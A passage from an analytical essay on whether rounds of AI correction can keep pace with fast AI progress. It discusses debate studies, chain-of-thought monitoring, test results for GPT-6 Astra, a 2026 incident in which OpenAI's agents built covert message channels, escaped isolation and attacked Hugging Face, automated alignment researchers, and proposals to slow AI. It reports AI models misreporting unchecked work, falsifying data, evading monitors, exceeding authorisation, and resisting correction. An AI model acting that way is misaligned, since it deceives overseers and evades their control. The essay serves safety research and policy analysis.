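4. In this setting, a small share of bad answers can't cause unacceptable harm.

The fourth claim excludes the first critical try, where a single bad decision could be fatal. Buhl and colleagues also assume the AI is only slightly better than people. They discuss how the argument might extend to more dangerous settings, but they don't think anyone can yet make a strong case even for this setting. If the plan worked, it would help correct the AIs that do research during a takeoff, but it wouldn't by itself show that a superintelligence is safe.

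### Changing an AI's mind

Philosophical proposals give reasons a larger role. *Towards Dialogues for Joint Human-AI Reasoning and Value Alignment* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil, 2024) calls for people and AI to inquire into ethical questions together rather than try to persuade each other. *AI Alignment Dialogues* (Chen, Tielman and Heylen, 2023) proposes conversations between users and software that helps them change their habits. A fitness app might infer from a month of missed runs that its user dislikes running. In a conversation, she could explain that she has been caring for a sick parent and wants to start again in spring.

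Conversations like this could fix a failure of outer alignment, in which the AI has the wrong idea of what people want. Both proposals are meant to help people and AI make better decisions. Neither addresses the arguments for expecting extinction, which concern an AI that understands people's reasons perfectly well but has different goals.

### One fault, from report to retest

In another invented case, a hospital pharmacist asks an AI to check 40 drug doses in a handbook against the original studies. The AI says it has checked all 40 and found no errors. A second AI, acting as a critic, reads the activity log and objects that the first AI opened only 31 of the studies. The pharmacist asks about the other nine. The first AI explains that it couldn't open them, that the doses looked normal, and that it thought a complete report would be more useful.

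The pharmacist tells the developer, whose engineers find the same habit in other work. They trace it to the human raters, who preferred reports that sounded complete and couldn't see which sources the AI had opened. The engineers show the raters the logs, add a written principle that the AI must say what it hasn't checked, and retrain the AI with higher rewards for admitting gaps. Finally, they give the new version fresh tasks, some with missing sources, and compare its reports with the logs.

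This repair can succeed only if it meets three conditions:

1. The AI's answers have to reveal the fault. Here, the first answer hid it, and the truth came out because there was a log.
2. The correction has to change what the AI does as well as what it says. An AI that learned to write "some sources may be incomplete" on every report would sound more careful without being so.
3. The correction has to carry over to the AI's successor. Otherwise, the engineers will have to find and fix the fault again in a more capable system.

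### Do an AI's answers reveal its faults?

Asking an AI what it did is unreliable. Astra occasionally falsified data in a simulated research task set by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI for deception. OpenAI reports that, in response to some follow-up questions, Astra repeated false claims to a person or withheld a correction.

Debate gives people a second source of information and can help them correct their own mistakes. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19, and their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after they read a debate between AIs. When a single AI adviser argued against what people already believed, accuracy fell from 62.8% to 58.7%.

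*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in total. The topics were little-known developments in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued opposite sides in three short turns each, and the judge could see all the evidence they had. In the main comparison, debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, where guessing would give 50%, while a single adviser made no significant difference.

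AI judges did less well. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that might be due to chance. This weakness matters because developers will have to use AI judges if AI research moves too fast for people to judge every debate.

Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation for such mixed results. They tested five pairs of AIs on programming problems and visual puzzles, with the weaker AI judging the stronger one's answers. A critic could agree or disagree with each answer. In three pairs, the critic improved the judge's score by about 14 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. In the other two, it made no difference. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked its claims instead of just summarising them. This explanation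 is tentative because it rests on only five pairs. Most of the benefit came from the first critique, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

As AI becomes more capable, it should be easy to find a critic that is better than the judge, but it may become much harder for the judge to check the critic's claims. In programming, the critic can supply an input that makes the code fail, but nobody knows of an equally simple test for whether an AI has the right goals.

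A debate can also reach the right verdict without revealing a debater's hidden aim. For example, an AI could correctly argue that a drug is safe but cite only the true studies that make one manufacturer look good. The judge would be right about the drug but get a skewed impression of the company. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) study this problem mathematically in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*. In their model, one AI reports a long series of probabilities, and another can challenge any that look wrong. The judge can measure each probability only roughly, so it must accept small errors. The first AI can therefore shift every number slightly to suit a hidden aim.

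The effect of these nudges can build up over a long debate. It is proportional to the number of rounds and to the square of the nudge's size, so an AI that halves its nudges needs four times as many rounds for the same effect. Holland and colleagues suggest having the challenger compare the reports over many rounds, so that small errors in the same direction add up and become noticeable. This limits the one strategy they studied but makes more work for the judge.

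### Reading the AI's reasoning

Today's models write out rough working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. It can expose a fault that doesn't show in the final answer, but it is becoming less dependable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's. Even when nobody asked Astra to hide anything, it tended to write less and often left out the evidence a monitor would need.

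Astra can also control what it writes in its chain of thought. OpenAI gave models problems with instructions about their reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters. In chains of thought of similar length, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. In one case, when told to think about anything except the question, Astra wrote about sunlight crossing a wooden desk and then gave the correct answer. A model that can do this could answer simple questions without revealing how it reached the answer.

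OpenAI also found no sign that Astra can hide complicated reasoning inside innocent-looking text, so Astra probably still has to write down its thinking on hard tasks. When OpenAI told Astra to sabotage the company's systems secretly, a sensitive monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions caught it almost every time, but the production monitor, which decides whether to page the security team, sometimes gave such cases too low a priority. Monitors that saw only actions generally did better with Astra than with Sol. People can still find faults, but they may have to rely more on what an AI does, as the pharmacist did with the log.

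Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers several times and can therefore do more of their thinking without writing it down. Several safety experts were less concerned about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could follow an AI's reasoning. OpenAI is quite confident that the design didn't cause Astra's greater control over its chain of thought, but it hasn't found out what did.

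### Does the AI behave differently?

The best recent evidence that corrections can change behaviour also comes from Astra. The table shows how often each model misbehaved in tests run by OpenAI and, in the last row, by Apollo.

| Behaviour in the test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to get around a refusal by a safety monitor | 5% | 0% |
| Works around a warning or an access barrier | 64% | 19% |
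| Attacks an off-limits system when a hacking task is too hard | 55.4% | 0% |
| Causes an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase, in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Falsifies data in a research task | 36% | 0.17% |

OpenAI built the first two tests after it finished training Astra, so the model couldn't have learned to pass them. The third was a response to a real incident in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face while working on hacking problems of the same kind. OpenAI says it didn't create training exercises to imitate the incident, but it penalises cheating and unauthorised actions wherever they occur in training. If so, the effect of those general penalties carried over to a situation Astra hadn't been trained on.

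These results don't show which method worked, because OpenAI changed many things between the two models, from the data in the first phase of training to the way it graded answers later. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tests debate more directly. One AI solves a problem, a second criticises the solution, the first replies, and a judge decides. Carro and colleagues call their result the first evidence that debate training makes an AI less likely to game its reward than ordinary training on AI feedback does. They also cite a study by Wells and colleagues in which debate training improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

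An outside test found that Astra still had the fault. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking tasks in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't say whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, sometimes inventing identities to get malicious code into other people's software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more clearly, it attacked outside targets in only 2 of 500 runs.

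So clear wording helped a lot. But in a sample of the runs most likely to go wrong, Astra always considered what the task allowed and still often went beyond it. It could state the rule without following it, which the second condition is meant to exclude.

Another problem is that Astra often suspects it is being tested. At its highest reasoning setting, it mentioned the possibility in 50.6% of Apollo's runs. Apollo, which had only three days, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence either way. The British results could also make Astra look worse than it would be in real use, if it attacked only targets it believed were fake.

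OpenAI tried to allow for this by replaying 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. Its monitor found seriously misaligned behaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. When OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious cases than Sol. This is evidence of a real improvement, but Astra may have suspected a test in some of the remaining tasks without writing it down.

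One of Apollo's results shows how reasons can change an AI system's behaviour without changing its goals. Astra had falsified data for a study of AI welfare in 0.17% of runs. Apollo repeated the task 20,000 times with an explanation of how inaccurate data would harm AI welfare, and Astra never falsified the data. At the earlier rate, it would have done so about 34 times. Astra may have become more truthful, or it may have cared about AI welfare all along and learned that lying wouldn't help. In the second case, the explanation corrected a belief, and Astra might falsify data again whenever it thought that would help.

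### Does a correction survive in the next model?

There is much less evidence on the third condition. At present, a correction reaches the next model mostly because people keep a record of it. OpenAI, for example, tested Astra against the tricks that had broken the safety training of earlier models, and used automated attackers to look for new ones. The developer of the hospital's AI would probably also keep the new ratings, the written principle and the tests with missing sources, and use them all on the successor.

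A developer can fix several faults in a new model and accidentally introduce others. Astra behaved better than Sol overall, but it searched for passwords and other credentials more often. Sol's reasoning was also fairly easy to monitor, and OpenAI wanted to preserve this property. Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor, even though OpenAI is fairly confident that it didn't train Astra directly on what its reasoning looked like.

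A successor may also have options that no earlier model had. In a September 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith used the term "dangerous input" for any situation in which an AI has a real chance of disempowering humanity. As with the first critical try, good behaviour learned in safe situations has to carry over to dangerous inputs the first time.

An AI that passes 20,000 independent tests could still plausibly fail about once in 6,700 decisions, or 150 times in a million similar ones. Buhl and colleagues' research assistant could probably make that many mistakes without a disaster, because its developer would catch and correct most of them. But an AI can't be allowed to fail even once on Carlsmith's dangerous inputs. The calculation is also too optimistic for those inputs, because they give the AI a real chance to take over, which no test has done.

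### Would a capable AI accept correction?

An AI is corrigible if it lets people change it or shut it down. Christiano has argued that developers don't have to get this exactly right at the start. A roughly corrigible AI wants people to stay in control, so it will point out the faults it notices in itself and help repair them. Each repair makes it more corrigible and the next repair easier. It will also want its successor to be corrigible, since that is what people want. If the hospital's AI had been like this, it would have told the pharmacist about the nine missing studies without being asked.

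Yudkowsky and Soares expect a capable AI to resist correction. Almost any goal gives an AI a reason to avoid being shut down or changed, because it can't achieve the goal if someone has switched it off. Yudkowsky compares training an AI to accept correction with teaching a system that understands arithmetic to say that 222 + 222 = 555. It might learn to give that answer in training, but the answer conflicts with everything else it knows, so the exception will probably fail on new problems. He adds that MIRI tried and failed to describe mathematically an agent that would let people shut it down without trying to cause the shutdown. He also thinks many of the reasons to resist may occur only to a very intelligent AI, in which case tests on today's models can't show whether such an AI would accept correction.

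The two sides are partly talking about different AIs. Corrections help an AI that mainly wants people to stay in control get what it wants, but they obstruct one that mainly wants something else. The underlying dispute is over whether training can produce the first kind of AI, and how imperfect that training can be and still succeed. An AI might gladly help remove what it regards as bugs but defend a faulty goal because it doesn't regard the goal as a fault. Christiano's process would then stop before correcting the goal that matters most.

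Carlsmith narrows Yudkowsky's claim without rejecting it. An AI has reason to seize power only if it plans ahead, cares about long-term results, and has a good enough chance of success. Someone who wants coffee in the next five minutes, for example, doesn't run for president to get it, because that would take too long and there are easier ways. Carlsmith worries that ordinary commercial pressure will produce AIs that plan ahead and care about long-term results. Their chance of success grows as AI becomes more powerful.

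Present evidence fits either view. Astra never tried to get around a monitor that refused its requests, which is a small example of accepting correction, but it had little to gain by resisting. The attacks in the British tests look more like attempts to finish a task than to protect its goals, so they aren't good evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares's view either.

If an AI did want to protect its goals, it might begin during training. Training can strengthen only behaviour that the AI tries, so an AI could avoid trying anything that would lead to a change it didn't want. In a debate, it might never use a good argument that it didn't want people to learn about. Yudkowsky also expects sufficiently capable AIs to cooperate with each other against the judge. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to rule out AIs holding back in training, although they have some early ideas. For example,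 developers could keep one debater fixed and train its opponent to beat it. If the fixed debater's score hardly drops, that is some evidence that it wasn't holding back during its own training.

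## How many rounds of correction fit into the time available?

Developers keep building new models while they correct existing ones. By the time they finish a round of correction, they may already have a more capable model, and the correction has to work on that one too.

### Drift

The drift of a round is how far the newest model has advanced by the end of the round. It is measured in months of progress at the old pace, and equals the length of the round in months times the pace multiplier. The next table assumes three-month rounds and an old pace of 14 ECI points a year, Epoch AI's figure for the period since late 2024.

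| Pace multiplier | Drift of a three-month round | In ECI points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 months | 3.5 |
| 2 | 6 months | 7 |
| 10 | 30 months | 35 |

In the last row, by the time developers finished correcting a model, the newest model would be ahead of it by more than twice the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8.

Drift also determines how many rounds of correction fit into a takeoff. Suppose further that superintelligence is ten years of progress, at the old pace, beyond automated AI research. Dividing those 120 months by the drift per round gives 40 rounds if the drift is 3 months and four rounds if it is 30 months.

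AI could speed up correction too. Suppose one month of a three-month round is human judgement, such as deciding whether a behaviour is a fault and whether to trust the repair, and AI does the other two months of work ten times as fast. The round then takes 1.2 months, and with a pace multiplier of 10, the drift falls from 30 months to 12. Even an infinitely fast AI couldn't bring the drift below 10 months, because the month of human judgement would remain.

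The human part matters more as progress gets faster. If AI speeds up its share of the correction as much as it speeds up progress, that share always adds two months of drift. The month of human work adds a number of months equal to the pace multiplier, so the total drift is 4 months at a multiplier of 2, 12 months at 10 and 52 months at 50. To keep the drift at 3 months with a multiplier of 10, people would have to do their month of work in three days.

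*Against racing to AGI* describes an argument that speed doesn't hurt correction much. Alignment researchers need powerful AI to study and to help with their research, so slowing AI down would slow them down too. By the arithmetic above, the argument holds for the work AI does but not for the work humans do.

The calculation leaves out work that neither people nor AI can speed up, such as a training run that takes a fixed number of days on the available chips. But a company can correct several faults at once, so the number of rounds limits only how often it can try again to fix the same fault. Drift also stops if the company stops building better models until the round is over.

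### The Hugging Face incident, day by day

The round lengths so far are invented, but a few events from 2026 show how long real rounds take. The best documented is the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, on which OpenAI published a technical report with exact times.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and meant to keep them off the internet. The agents found that they could leave each other messages on Artifactory, a shared server that supplied them with software, and later that they could reach the internet through it.

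| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the server; around this time an OpenAI team sees some of the activity |
| 27 June | A security alarm goes off, and on-call staff advise that the test can continue |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of the server, rebuilds it and closes the holes |
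| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were probably responsible |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops training the main model involved |
| 18 August | OpenAI says it paused some training for two weeks |
| 3 September | OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra |

On 18 August, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold. OpenAI said some work had resumed under stronger controls while other work remained paused.

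OpenAI took 69 days from the first message to work out what its agents had done, and another 45 days to launch a model that behaved better. Counted as one round of correction, that is 114 days, or almost four months. At the pace METR estimated for Anthropic, 1.9 times the old one, AI capabilities would advance during such a round as much as they used to in about seven months. OpenAI's own capability index suggests a pace nearer 1.2 times the old one, which would reduce the seven months to between four and five.

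Most of the 69 days passed after people had seen part of the problem. When the alarm went off on 27 June, responders traced it to the right test and noticed that the agents were using the server as a message board, but they let the test continue. OpenAI says the incident response leaders still didn't see the significance of the messages in early July. Faster AI research wouldn't have helped with this step, because someone had to recognise that the evidence pointed to a serious fault.

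The problem also got worse during the delay, because OpenAI was training the main model involved while the message board was open. The company later found from its records that training had rewarded agents for using improvised channels like this one, and that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had become much more common as training went on.

Better monitoring could greatly shorten this part of a round. OpenAI says the monitor it now runs would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying event, and it expects them to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. But the monitor relies partly on the models' chains of thought. In passages quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports that its November model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading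 this kind of monitoring in some tests.

The repair probably took longer than the 45 days after OpenAI identified its agents. OpenAI says many of the alignment methods it now relies on were in development well before the incident. But it learned afterwards that agents that couldn't solve a task as intended had looked for another way, which had sometimes earned them a reward in training. Of the 898 hacking tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

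### Security repairs and changes in behaviour

OpenAI completed a small round of correction on 5 and 6 July, but it corrected only the security, not what the agents tried to do when a task was too hard. Engineers found the intrusion, removed the password that the agents shared, blocked the routes they had used and rebuilt the server. Less than 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online, agents were back on the internet by a different route.

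Much of the later work was also about security, including stronger isolation for the agents and tighter limits on network access. These repairs can prevent a disaster while developers work on the fault itself. Developers can sometimes make them in days because they don't have to change the AI's goals. But people have to keep finding security holes before the AI does. In September, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, another agent got through a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions, and the company stopped that training run and paused similar work.

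Instructions are an even faster way to correct a model, because a developer can add one in minutes and apply it to every copy. OpenAI found that its models could become more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the hacking test when it gave them the instructions and software that its customers' models use. But the correction lasts only as long as the instructions are in place, and the July tests ran without them.

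The best evidence of a deeper correction is that GPT-6 Astra stayed within its limits in the test modelled on the incident, without a new barrier around it. It is harder to say whether its goals had changed, given its attacks in the British tests.

### A correction that didn't last

On 28 September, less than four weeks after launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI shelved its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Rai (2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*), the new model went beyond what users had authorised and didn't always report its actions truthfully. Going beyond authorisation resembles the fault that GPT-6 Astra had seemed to be free of.

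GPT-6.1 Astra had also become better at finishing difficult tasks. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the Wall Street Journal that it is hard to make an AI push through obstacles and still respect its limits. The main model in the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, had the same combination of traits. OpenAI didn't yet know why Astra had got worse. If persistence was the cause, developers may have to repeat this correction with each new model, because customers want AI that doesn't give up.

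OpenAI kept the underlying model. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* describes its plan to look for the cause and then use more reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, five to nine weeks after the cancellation, so this round of correction took up to two months to produce a model OpenAI was willing to release. The new model did about as well as September's GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but its reporting was less honest, as it was more likely to leave out known obstacles. Zvi adds that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, which makes its similar scores less reassuring.

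OpenAI had more success with a smaller model, GPT-6.1 Sol, which it released shortly after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. In a safety stress test of computer use, GPT-6.1 Sol failed 4.3% of the time, compared with 17.4% for GPT-6 Sol, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra*. Developers can evidently reduce some faults a lot between minor versions when they have a test for them.

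### Can AI do the correcting?

If a fault is measurable, AI can search for a way to train it out. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tried this with ten known faults, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy, which means agreeing with users when they are wrong. Two of the three work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme. They assigned each fault to a team of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, and each agent repeated the same steps for up to 48 hours:

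1. It reads a survey of earlier research and the results of the other agents.
2. It proposes a training method and describes it in a short paper before it sees any results.
3. An AI monitor checks the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions.
4. The agent trains a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. A separate program tests the model for the fault and rejects it if it has become clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

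The score measures what share of the gap between the original model and a perfect one the method closes, averaged over three to five benchmarks. The average is a geometric mean, so a method that closes none of the gap on one benchmark scores zero, however well it does on the others. With two benchmarks, closing 40% of the gap on one and 10% on the other would give a score of 20%.

For all ten faults, the top method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. When agents worked on only one benchmark, their methods didn't generalise, so someone has to build several different tests of a fault before the agents can start.

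To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the faults. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150.

This doesn't show that the agents are better researchers. The people couldn't test or revise their ideas, while the agents tried about 150 methods for each fault and reported the best, which favours methods with lucky scores. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's other abilities intact, so the agents had very little to beat. They needed 8.6 hours on the other four. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They suggest that people choose the tests, agents search for promising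 methods, and people then refine those methods.

A second experiment is closer to what people would need during a takeoff. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours correcting an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that hadn't yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. The corrected model scored 65% in simulated conversations that test for the ten faults, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. So a weaker AI did much of the work of aligning a stronger one. However, the early version had already had some training relevant to alignment, and the test didn't cover other faults.

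These agents speed up the third step of a round (changing the system) and part of the fourth (checking the change). If they had cut the last 45 days of the Hugging Face round to two, the round would still have taken 71 days, because noticing the fault took 69. With a pace multiplier of 10, the drift would have fallen from about 37 months to 23.

### Faults without a test, and researchers with a fault

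Chen and colleagues studied faults that people already knew about and could measure. An agent can't search for a fix if nobody has a test for the fault. Some faults may be too rare or mild in weaker models for anyone to have built a test for them, and a deceptively misaligned model could pass the tests that do exist.

Some faults also take much longer to test. In the experiment, each of the five agents could try about 30 methods in 48 hours because one attempt took less than two hours. If a fault appears only while an AI works on a two-day task, 30 attempts in a row take at least 60 days. A company could run more attempts in parallel, but then each attempt could draw on fewer earlier results. When Chen and colleagues stopped the agents from seeing each other's results, the best method closed 17.1% of the gap instead of 23.3%, although they ran this comparison only once. They worry that alignment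 will improve more slowly than capabilities because feedback on capabilities is easier to get.

They also didn't test whether the corrections last through a long period of further reinforcement learning on other tasks. A company that wants a more capable model will usually do more of that training, and GPT-6.1 Astra shows that good behaviour in one version doesn't guarantee it in the next.

The AI that does the research may be misaligned too. The monitors caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, but in others it tried to get a forbidden plan past the reviewer by disguising it. None of the cheating produced a winning method. Chen and colleagues point out that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and an AI more determined to get a high score might tamper with the tests.

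OpenAI warns of a similar danger in its own research. According to the GPT-6.2 Astra system card, as quoted by Zvi, a model could alter test results, produce unsuitable training data or mislead researchers about an experiment, and such work might look ordinary. An AI with GPT-6.1 Astra's habit of misreporting what it has done would be a poor choice for this job, because people would have to check its work closely, which would lengthen the part of the round that AI can't speed up.

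### Three scenarios

The next table combines these pieces, using assumed values for every input. Superintelligence is again ten years of progress at the old pace beyond automated research, and each pace in the table stays constant. The three paces correspond roughly to MacAskill's, Christiano's and Erdil's figures for a takeoff. Where AI helps, it speeds up two months of each round by the same factor as overall progress.

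| | Slow | Middle | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace multiplier | 4 | 10 | 20 |
| Time from automated research to superintelligence | 30 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| No help from AI, three-month rounds | 10 rounds, drift 12 months | 4 rounds, drift 30 months | 2 rounds, drift 60 months |
| AI helps, people need one month per round | 20 rounds, drift 6 months | 10 rounds, drift 12 months | 5 rounds, drift 22 months |
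| AI helps, people need three days per round | 50 rounds, drift 2.4 months | 40 rounds, drift 3 months | 30 rounds, drift 4 months |

If superintelligence is only five years away at the old pace of progress, each estimate of the number of rounds falls by about half. If the pace keeps rising during the takeoff, as it does in *AI 2027*, the last rounds, which involve the most dangerous models, drift the most.

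If automated research arrives in December 2027, a year from now, people would also have time beforehand for three rounds of correction the length of the Hugging Face one.

In the fast scenario, cutting the human part of each round from a month to three days allows six times as many rounds, while moving to the slow scenario with the human part still at a month allows only four times as many. Dialogue-based approaches could shorten the human part if AIs do most of the talking. Two AIs can argue in minutes, and an AI judge can decide almost at once, but AI judges don't reliably benefit from debate as people do. If people have to read the arguments and decide themselves, three days is very little time. At OpenAI, 23 days passed between the alarm on 27 June and the discovery of what the agents had done.

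## Can the time available be lengthened?

People can fit in more rounds of correction by shortening each round or by slowing AI progress. The AI Futures Project's forecast of SAR in 2027 assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Lifland and colleagues call for such a slowdown, through an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

Supporters of slowing AI development often call it "pacing the frontier". AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses the term to mean controlling when developers build AI above a chosen level of capability, in one country or worldwide. This could range from a two-week wait to a halt of several decades.

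### Four proposals

MIRI wants the longest delay. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty that would halt progress toward superintelligence until people can build it safely. In Plan A, a scenario in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence. The group recommends this scenario but doesn't predict it.

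In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, proposes starting with the companies. He asks them to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and then to agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Chan and colleagues list measures for governments, including a limit on how fast capabilities advance and the option to shut down high-stakes experiments.

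| Proposal | Who must agree | How others would check | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | The US and China, then nearly every other country | Chip tracking, inspectors, interviews with researchers | As long as alignment takes, potentially decades |
| Plan A | The US and Chinese governments | Safeguards against cheating by any country | Ten years, from 2030 to 2040 |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Companies, then democratic governments, then China if possible | Evaluators embedded in each company | "An extra year or two" |
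| Chan and colleagues | National governments, and other countries if necessary | Embedded auditors and compulsory reporting | No figure |

### Limiting chips and research

The draft treaty bans training runs that take more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, a limit slightly below what developers used for some near-frontier models in 2025. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. To enforce this, governments would find the world's existing AI chips and track new ones. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

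Limits on chips aren't enough if algorithms keep improving. At the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues cite, an unmonitored training run just below 10^22 operations could achieve in a little over four years what takes 10^24 today. The treaty therefore also bans research that advances toward superintelligence. Governments would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers, which is feasible because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But a new idea is much easier to hide than a data centre, and a single idea can make a large difference. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary algorithmic progress.

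Scher and colleagues thought the treaty would work if countries adopted it in 2025, but warned that advances in AI could weaken it. They also said the political will didn't exist, so they proposed building up to the treaty in stages.

Plan A would allow more progress. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* describes a pause of a couple of years, with "pretty far-out" ways of preventing cheating. In the scenario, governments also limit AI progress and robot production, although the economy still grows enormously during the 2030s. One reader of the launch post objected that the scenario seems to assume political leaders will share the AI safety community's view of superintelligence by 2028. That might be too late, because the AI Futures Project has moved its forecast for SAR to 2027 since publishing Plan A.

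### Speed limits and waiting periods

In June, Amodei's company, Anthropic, asked for a globally coordinated agreement to pause AI development temporarily, or at least slow it down, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he thinks companies can build it safely. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants him to say whether he would support a pause that included every relevant country, since the concern about authoritarian states wouldn't apply to it.

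Amodei instead proposes a law with a waiting period. For 60 to 90 days after a company develops a significantly more capable model, it couldn't use that model to improve future ones. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much this and two smaller measures would delay AI:

| Measure | Median delay to SAR | Median delay to TED-AI |
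|---|---|---|
| 60–90-day wait before each new model helps with research | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| One six-week delay to pretraining | 2 to 3 days | 2 to 3 days |

For the last measure, Lifland gives one figure for the arrival of dangerous capabilities in general, which he thinks is slightly too low. The delay is short because the company continues its research in the meantime, so training can use six weeks' worth of better algorithms when it starts.

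In the first row, the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Lifland calls this assumption generous, and it still leaves time for only one extra three-month round before TED-AI. But a waiting period may help correction more than this suggests, because it gives people time with each model before that model helps to build its successor. In 90 days they could almost complete a three-month round, but not the Hugging Face round, which took 114 days. After 14 days, OpenAI still hadn't noticed what its agents were doing.

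The speed limit that Chan and colleagues suggest would restrict progress directly. If getting from automated research to superintelligence takes ten years of progress at the old pace, a limit of twice that pace would make the takeoff last five years. That would allow 20 three-month rounds, compared with four at ten times the old pace. But inspectors would have to measure a company's pace accurately enough to catch violations, which would be hard. METR estimated Anthropic's pace at about twice the old one but wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times.

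### What companies and governments have done

Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, and will delay further if it isn't satisfied with its safety work by then. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models. These decisions are voluntary, and Anthropic could reverse them.

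OpenAI had already paused some training twice in 2026 when it proposed a different kind of limit, on the same day as Amodei's second essay. Its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, want AI companies to agree on how far superintelligence may surpass people, and to raise that limit as safety methods improve. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, they think the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

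OpenAI's proposal would measure capability partly by perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts the next word of a text. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist admits perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal also doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

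Both companies have promised to admit embedded evaluators. Zvi says the evaluators aren't getting the same access as employees, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. The evaluators' access matters for every proposal in the first table, because no company or country can safely slow down for long unless it can tell whether its rivals are slowing down too.

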